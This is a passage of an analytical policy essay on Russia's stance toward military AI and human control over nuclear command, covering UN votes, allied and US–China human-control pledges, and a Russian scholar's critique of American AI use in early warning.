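Most official Russian statements on military AI concern autonomous weapons. In a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva in March 2019, quoted by Kozyulin, the Russian delegation argued that such weapons could outperform human operators, make fewer mistakes, and reduce harm caused by an operator's mental state, tiredness or moral and religious attitudes. In November 2023, 164 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, and Russia was one of five that voted against it. The Foreign Ministry said that existing international law fully applied, and saw no grounds for a new treaty or a moratorium.

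Russia also opposed a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. According to Kozyulin, Russia objected that the resolution undermined the Geneva talks and imposed standards of "responsible use" that drew on initiatives by Western and other regional groups.

The view that a machine may do better than a tired or emotional operator is very different from Karakayev's insistence on human duty crews. Both can be Russian policy, because a mistake by one battlefield weapon is far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch. Bendett (2023) reported in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that the Defence Ministry treats AI as a tool for decision-making and that a "human-in-the-loop" approach guides its research on uncrewed systems. None of this is a formal commitment about nuclear launch.

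In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warning and advice behind the order, though the pledge doesn't specify an independent check. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording is narrower, and a country could follow it while relying completely on AI for its warnings.

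We found no equivalent Russian pledge and no official Russian reply to these statements. The closest thing is a reaction from Stefanovich, an independent scholar, who called American efforts to impose "meaningful human control" on nuclear command "rather cynical" in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025). He pointed out that the head of American nuclear forces wanted to use AI to improve command and control, and that the company Anduril was supplying software to process military satellite data, including for early warning.

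This shows that the United States wants AI in its nuclear systems, but not that the pledge is insincere. A country can use AI to process satellite data and still require a person to check the result and give the order. Stefanovich makes a more serious point in a footnote, where he cites Israel's use of the Lavender software in Gaza as an example of people approving targets generated with the help of AI. The promise of human control means very little if an officer approves the system's output every time.

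He also suggested, more practically, that governments could disclose something about how they use decision-support systems, including those in early warning, and could each declare what they consider always unacceptable. These declarations would be hard to verify, and he called existing ones "far from ideal", but he thought they might serve as first steps. To be useful for nuclear warning, they would have to explain what an officer can consult besides the AI's output.

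In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Russia and the United States voted against it. Washington had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution doesn't imply support for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Governments may object to the wording, or they may not want the General Assembly to discuss their nuclear systems at all. Stefanovich's remark about the "extreme sensitivity" of nuclear command suggests that Moscow would sympathize with the second reason.
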